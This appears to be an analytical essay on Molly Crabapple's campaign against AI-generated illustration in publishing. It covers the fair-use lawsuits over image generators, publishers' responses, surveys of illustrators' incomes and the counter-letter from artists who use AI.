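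The difference between human and machine imitation is mainly one of scale, as Bonner concedes, though he is unsure whether scale changes the ethics. Scale seems to matter a good deal here. A young illustrator who imitates Crabapple needs years of practice, can accept only so many commissions, and will probably develop a style of her own. A generator can supply imitations to any number of clients at once for almost nothing.

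Glenn Lowry, who ran the Museum of Modern Art for three decades and commissioned Anadol's installation, compares the reaction to AI with the early reaction to photography. He told CBS News that in both cases people had to work out what it meant to take the human hand out of making an image. He also doubts that anyone can stop technology. Crabapple had answered the comparison in 2023, telling Document Journal that "Cameras aren't built on paintings" and Marketplace that photographers had not broken into painters' studios to make the camera.

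This is a good answer about how the camera and the image generator came to exist, but it does not address Lowry's point that a technology can look like the end of art and then become another form of it. Still, photography is not a very reassuring precedent for illustrators, because it ruined the trade in painted miniature portraits while art as a whole did well.

Anadol largely accepts the complaint about commercial generators. He told CBS News that since 2020 he has used only "ethically sourced" data, and that his studio always begins with permission. He has trained systems on NASA's pictures of Earth and on open-access material from the archive of the architect Frank Gehry. For the museum installation, he used publicly available data about the museum's whole collection. Crabapple might still object to some of this work, because a museum's permission is not permission from every artist in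 its collection. But his practice suggests that an artist can make ambitious AI art without scraping the web in bulk.

Permission might not satisfy her. The op-ed allowed for datasets of volunteered work, which suggests that consent could make a generator acceptable. But six months later, when Marketplace asked whether artists could benefit from using the tools, she said no, because anyone who uploads work is training the system "to compete with you". A generator trained only on licensed pictures would avoid the charge of theft but could still put illustrators out of work.

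### Fair use and the artists' lawsuit

In the United States, the theft charge depends legally in large part on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the original; how much the defendant copied; and the effect on the original's market. AI companies argue that their systems learn from pictures much as a person would and produce something new.

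Copying a picture to train a model is separate from producing a picture in someone's style. Copyright protects a particular drawing, not a style. If a generator reproduces the composition of one of Crabapple's Aleppo drawings, she may have a claim over the output. She probably has no claim if it draws a new street in her manner, even though this may do her more harm. Companies rely on this distinction. In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing that training was fair use and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

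US courts have not settled whether training a generative model is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in cases about books. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling on pirated books gives illustrators limited help, because LAION mostly linked to pictures on open websites.

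Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta days later. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the use highly transformative, so the writers suing Meta needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. The two judges disagreed about the argument Saltz makes. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria replied that their effects on the market were "not remotely like" each other, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. He thought this would often make training without permission illegal. Illustrators may have better evidence than the writers did, since users can type in an artist's name and get a substitute for the artist's work.

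Copyright owners won in a more important court on 29 September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence. Ross had used the legal summaries of its rival Thomson Reuters to train a search engine for lawyers. It was the first US appeals ruling on AI training, but Ross's system found existing court opinions and generated nothing new, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), who writes for a group that represents copyright owners, expects the reasoning to spread. Courts in California, where the artists' case is, do not have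 to follow the ruling.

A ruling on generative AI may come sooner from New York, where a judge is considering fair use in the combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Midjourney and Runway have filed a brief supporting the defendants.

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed the class action closest to Crabapple's complaint. Crabapple is not a plaintiff, but she told Marketplace that she supported them "with all my heart". The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead, along with claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The Lanham Act claims partly concern a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles Midjourney's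 founder had promoted, so they may give artists some protection for their names, even though copyright does not protect their styles.

The case has moved slowly. On 28 September 2026 Orrick granted the artists more time, over Stability AI's objection. Their opening expert reports are now due on 8 December 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), he will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays, but he has set no trial date. If he certifies a class, it could include artists such as Crabapple who never sued, depending on how he defines it and whether they registered their copyrights.

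## The campaign to keep AI images out of publishing

Since 2023 Crabapple has campaigned for publishers to stop using AI-generated images, which art directors can do at once, whereas the artists' lawsuit may take years to settle anything. That March she said in PBS News Hour's *Artificial intelligence raises questions about future of art* (2023) that companies which had commissioned beautiful book covers a year earlier were now making covers with AI. She thought image generators would destroy the incomes of people who drew for a living, though not human creativity.

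### The festival and the Center

*The New Luddites Aren't Backing Down*, an article in The Atlantic, reports that Crabapple used a panel at a journalism conference to attack generative AI. This was probably her April 2023 session at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia, Italy. The festival had billed it as a conversation about how drawing from life gets readers to slow down and look, and its programme did not mention AI. But AI was relevant to the audience, since reporters and editors work for the organisations that commission illustrations.

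Crabapple appeared on stage with the journalist Marisa Mazria Katz, who had earlier commissioned her to cover Guantánamo and the Chelsea Manning trial for Creative Time Reports, a website where artists responded to the news. Katz and the curator Jake Charles Rees had just launched the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting. The Rhode Island School of Design, where Katz teaches, describes it as a nonprofit that produces artist-led investigations. According to the Center for Artistic Activism's *Marisa Mazria Katz*, the new center brings journalists and artists together so that public-interest stories have more effect on readers.

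Crabapple, an artist Katz had worked with for years, wrote the open letter with the Center, though she was not one of its founders. The Center had its own reasons to care, because it is hard to persuade a newsroom to hire artists if it can get pictures for free.

### The open letter

"Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing" came out on 2 May 2023, according to the column *Should we consider AI-generated images art?*. It calls on artists, publishers, journalists, editors and the leaders of journalism unions to take "a pledge for human values" against replacing human-made art with generated images. Including the unions made sense because they can negotiate limits on AI into contracts, which bind publishers more firmly than a pledge.

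The pledge sets no deadline and includes no way to check who keeps it. An editor with no art budget could also argue that a generated picture had replaced nobody. Crabapple was blunter in June, when she told Marketplace that publications should "absolutely boycott" AI-generated work.

The letter argues that publishers' business depends on copyright, so they should not buy from companies that ignore other people's copyrights. An editor can accept this without any opinion on whether a machine can be creative, but only if she also accepts the charge of theft.

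The letter makes a separate economic argument. Generators produce polished pictures for pennies, faster than anyone can draw, so illustrators cannot compete on price or speed. The letter predicts that "only a tiny elite of artists" will stay in business, selling their work as a luxury. Crabapple told Marketplace that the "really fancy places" would probably keep using human art because it looks better, while the routine jobs that most illustrators live on would disappear. She said that her own position was good, but that the friends she had grown up with in the trade were already seeing less work and smaller budgets.

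She thought people often missed this because they treated artists as a single group. A gallery artist may sell one piece to a rich collector for a lot of money, while an illustrator makes many drawings, often for little. In her interview with Document Journal, she compared the two to Alexander McQueen and the man who hems your trousers.

Many of the best-known signatories were writers and broadcasters. Artnet News' *Molly Crabapple Has Posted an Open Letter by 1,000 Cultural Luminaries* names the author Naomi Klein, the MSNBC commentator Chris Hayes, the playwright V and the journalists Rula Jebreal and Spencer Ackerman. Hypebeast's *Artists, Writers and Activists Open Petition Against the Use of AI Artwork* adds Aja Romano of Vox and Jake Hanrahan of Popular Front. Their support is useful because a bestselling author can often insist on a human illustrator for her cover.

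The signature counts conflict. Artnet News reported nearly 1,000 at the launch, and six weeks later Crabapple told Marketplace that "like, 7,000" people had signed. A later Hyperallergic report put the number at more than 4,000. The total would not usually fall, so Crabapple's figure may have been a loose estimate, or Hyperallergic may have used an old count.

### Refusal, ridicule and the law

In interviews that spring and summer, Crabapple repeatedly disputed the idea that AI is inevitable, which she thought people used to shut down dissent. "Nothing humans do is inevitable", she told Document Journal. This was also the theme of *Why AI is a Threat to Artists*, her episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us.

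Her historical example was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that she said factory owners had commissioned to break the power of striking workers. It is a good example of employers choosing a technology to weaken labour, but a less useful forecast, because the men who tended the new mules in Lancashire went on to form one of Britain's strongest unions. Crabapple did not expect illustrators to adapt in this way. "People say 'adopt or die,'" she told Document Journal, but for illustrators "there's only die". In the same interview she called the risk "existential", meaning that it threatened their trade.

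She also warned that young artists would never get a first job and that readers would get used to worse pictures. The new jobs created by AI, she said, would be repetitive and badly paid, and the workers would be easy to replace.

Crabapple also wanted legislation. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had made Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built on children's data that it had collected illegally. Crabapple hoped the agency would make the image companies destroy their algorithms too, so that they would have to retrain their systems with artists' consent. The precedent is narrow, because Weight Watchers had broken a specific law on children's privacy, whereas US courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted pictures is illegal.

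On 12 April 2024 she made the argument to art students in *What's Work Got to Do With It?*, a fifteen-minute talk at the Rhode Island School of Design. In March 2025 she spoke at John Cabot University in Rome about her reporting and posters, and about AI as a threat to illustrators' livelihoods.

The part of the campaign most like her Occupy days was an evening workshop on Manhattan's Lower East Side called "Artists Against the Slop Beast". "Slop" is slang for the mass of poor-quality material people make with AI. Crabapple led the workshop with the technology editor Edward Ongweso Jr. and the Tech Action Working Group of the Democratic Socialists of America. Hyperallergic reports that the organisers wanted people to see AI as a means of mass surveillance as well as a threat to satisfying work.

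They suggested that people start with organisations they already belonged to, however small, and get them to ban AI for every task, from drafting statements to making pictures for social media. A ban in a tenants' group will save very few commissions, but it probably helps by making refusal to use AI seem normal, and the group can adopt it without help from Congress.

Crabapple also advises people to mock companies online when they use generated pictures in their marketing. "Tell them it looks uncool", she told Hyperallergic. She said she had seen companies back down but did not name any. The tactic could plausibly work on businesses that buy pictures to look stylish.

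The stigma against AI art is strong within the trade. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), one illustrator wrote that being caught with AI art was "a death sentence" and that art directors would immediately blacklist the offender. But people who draw everything themselves also come under suspicion. Another artist in the study now records the making of most pieces after seeing others falsely accused.

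### What publishers did

Some publishers had begun using generated images before the letter. Cosmopolitan and The Economist put them on covers in June 2022. Crabapple complained to Marketplace that Al Jazeera was using AI to make "very mediocre comics" about Middle Eastern history, which she thought were just good enough to replace a paid artist's work.

Wired had also published rules close to what she wanted, two months before the letter. It said it would not use generated images in place of stock photographs, because many photographers depend on selling to stock libraries. It would still commission artists who used AI, provided they contributed significant creative work of their own. The Associated Press issued guidance in August 2023 that was mainly about deception and did not require newsrooms to employ illustrators. The AP barred generated images that gave a false picture of reality,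 but allowed labelled ones when AI art was itself the news.

Even a publisher willing to ban AI images will find the ban hard to keep if it doesn't also check its suppliers. In May 2023 readers noticed that Bloomsbury's British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's *House of Earth and Blood* had an AI-generated wolf on the cover. Bloomsbury said its designers had licensed the picture from a photo library without knowing its origin.

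Authors later made similar demands about whole books. OPB's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) describes a letter in which more than 70 writers, including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, asked the largest American publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines". More than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition in under a day.

It is hard to say how much, if anything, Crabapple contributed to this resistance, but publishing does seem more resistant to AI than other industries. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that publishing clients "strongly enforce" against AI, while advertising clients do so less. Across the whole survey, roughly a third of artists had bosses or clients who encouraged AI, a third had ones who discouraged it, and a third had ones who did neither. Freelancers more often faced discouragement, while employees of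 larger firms more often faced pressure to use AI.

### Illustrators' work since 2023

The best evidence that generators displace illustrators comes from Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) tracked artists who were already posting there when a prominent image generator launched and who did not adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators uploaded significantly fewer pictures after the launch. Comic artists were less affected, probably because a comic needs the same style from panel to panel, which was hard to produce with generators.

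Viewers also bookmarked fewer of the illustrations. The illustrators who cut back most drew characters from the franchises that attracted the most AI pictures, a pattern that a general slump would not easily explain. However, these findings concern uploads to a site full of fan art and may not apply to magazine commissions.

Researchers have asked artists about income directly, but the survey results vary a great deal. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, after checking portfolios or recruiting through people they trusted. Of these, 54% thought AI had reduced their income, 75% that it had made their work less secure and 90% that it had reduced their opportunities to earn. These figures are probably too high for the profession as a whole. Most respondents came through the first author's online networks, the researchers described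 the survey in the invitation as being about effects on the workplace, and 99% of those who answered disliked generative AI.

About 403 illustrators answered the survey in Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026). Around 60% said AI had affected their work or income in the past year, and 12% said it had not. Publishing had the lowest share reporting harm, which apparently means a significant effect, at 24%. The share was in the low to mid 30s for editorial work and 40% for motion and animation. Creative Boom says it cannot tell whether AI was pushing rates down or being blamed for a slow year.

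Japanese figures are lower. A Nikkei survey of about 300 creators in spring 2026, reported in Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, found that 22% had lost income to AI, 9% had gained and 49% had seen no change. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that a Freelance League of Japan survey, the largest with 24,991 responses, found the smallest share losing income, about 12%. A 12% chance of losing income to a new technology in one year is still serious, and 2.7% had lost more than half their income.

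*Brave New World?*, a January 2026 report by several British creators' organisations, drew on evidence from more than 10,000 people, according to Creative Boom's article of the same name. Publishers Weekly reported from it that 37% of illustrators in the Society of Authors had lost earnings to AI and 26% had seen commissions cancelled or redirected. The 26% figure, at least, probably comes from a January 2024 Society of Authors survey, which Theatrefullstop says received nearly 800 responses from authors of all kinds.

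Illustrators were already struggling financially before AI image generators arrived. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that British visual artists' median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500 a year. Image generators were widely available for only the last year or so of that period. Because illustrators were already poorly paid, their later losses are harder to attribute to the generators and harder to bear.

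The Daily Cartoonist (2025), summarizing the State of Illustration survey, reported that median earnings in the US and UK were rising for full-time illustrators and shrinking for part-timers, and that more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. This looks like the early part of the split Crabapple predicted, though the "tiny elite" has not arrived, since full-timers are a much larger group. The rise may also be partly an illusion, because if full-timers who lose work become part-timers, the median among those who remain can go up without anyone earning more.

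There are also signs of the luxury market. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* reports that some illustrators and agencies thrived in 2025 because clients would pay more for visible brushwork. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) cites a six-month rise in American job postings for creative professionals as evidence of "redistribution rather than replacement". But Adobe sells AI image tools, and job postings are weak evidence about freelance commissions, which are how most illustrators work. The evidence so far suggests the letter was right about the direction of change but too pessimistic about its speed.

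### Can readers tell?

The letter also claims that AI will never make art "satisfactorily", because it can only vary what already exists and has no insight, wit or originality. If this is a claim about what people enjoy, blind comparisons do not support it. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to sort fifty pictures into human art and AI images. The typical score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and the two best-liked pictures were both AI images. Alexander had chosen good AI pictures and avoided the obvious ones, but an art director would do the same, and generators have improved since then.

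His test did not measure whether a picture made a clever point about an article, which is a large part of an editorial illustrator's job. The designer Marian Bantjes thought this skill would protect the best illustrators. In *Artificial idiot*, an essay for Eye magazine, Bantjes (2023) quoted Crabapple as an example of "hyperbolic venting" and argued that generators did not threaten people who worked with ideas, wit and knowledge of the client. Bantjes had already lost a typesetting job to new technology and seen hundreds of people copy her style, and her attitude was "c'est la vie".

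Bantjes and Crabapple agreed that AI images lacked wit, but they disagreed about whether clients would care. Crabapple told Hyperallergic that a generated picture only had to be "good enough to get on the page". Her view has held up better, because Bantjes was using a 2023 version of Midjourney that left out much of what she asked for, and a client today can ask a chatbot for a visual pun and have the picture a minute later.

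People seem to care who made a picture when they are told. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed volunteers pictures that were all AI-generated, but labelled some as human work. The volunteers liked those more and found them more beautiful and profound. This suggests that Crabapple would do better to demand labels than to insist that AI pictures always look bad. Some clients already demand proof that creators have not used AI, as 24% of creators reported in the Nikkei survey.

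### The artists on the other side

In September 2023 more than 70 artists who use generative AI published a letter of their own, addressed to Senator Chuck Schumer and the US Congress. Creative Commons, a nonprofit best known for licences that let people share their work, helped them write it. Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023) gives the text. The signatories say that art has been a career for people with money, "abled bodies" and the right connections, and that AI lowers these barriers. They deny that their work is theft, and say that many artists are afraid to use the tools because of the backlash.

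Creative Commons announced the letter in *An Open Letter from Artists Using Generative AI*. Elizabeth Ann West, a novelist with chronic health problems, said in the announcement that AI had let her earn a living wage again and publish three books in a year. But the signatories also included Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis, two founders of Runway, which is now a defendant in the artists' lawsuit.

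Crabapple tells artists who see a benefit in the tools that they are training their own competitor. This is sometimes true, depending on a company's terms, but using a copy of Stable Diffusion on one's own computer does not train it. Her answer also doesn't help West, who needed a way to keep working. But West does not speak for all disabled artists. A quarter of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey identified as disabled, and almost everyone in it disliked generative AI.

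Creative Commons also reports that artists who use AI have received harassment and even death threats. Crabapple recommends ridiculing companies, which can withstand it, but online mockery is not always limited to companies.

Rob Sheridan, an art director who signed the Creative Commons letter, has politics close to Crabapple's. He blames "predatory capitalism" for the threat to artists' jobs and wants labour organising, universal healthcare and a guaranteed income. But he thinks banning the tools would plug "one small hole" in the dam while taking an opportunity away from small creators. Crabapple would probably agree with him about healthcare. An illustrator who loses a commission this month, though, cannot wait for a guaranteed income, and a magazine could help her straight away by hiring her.
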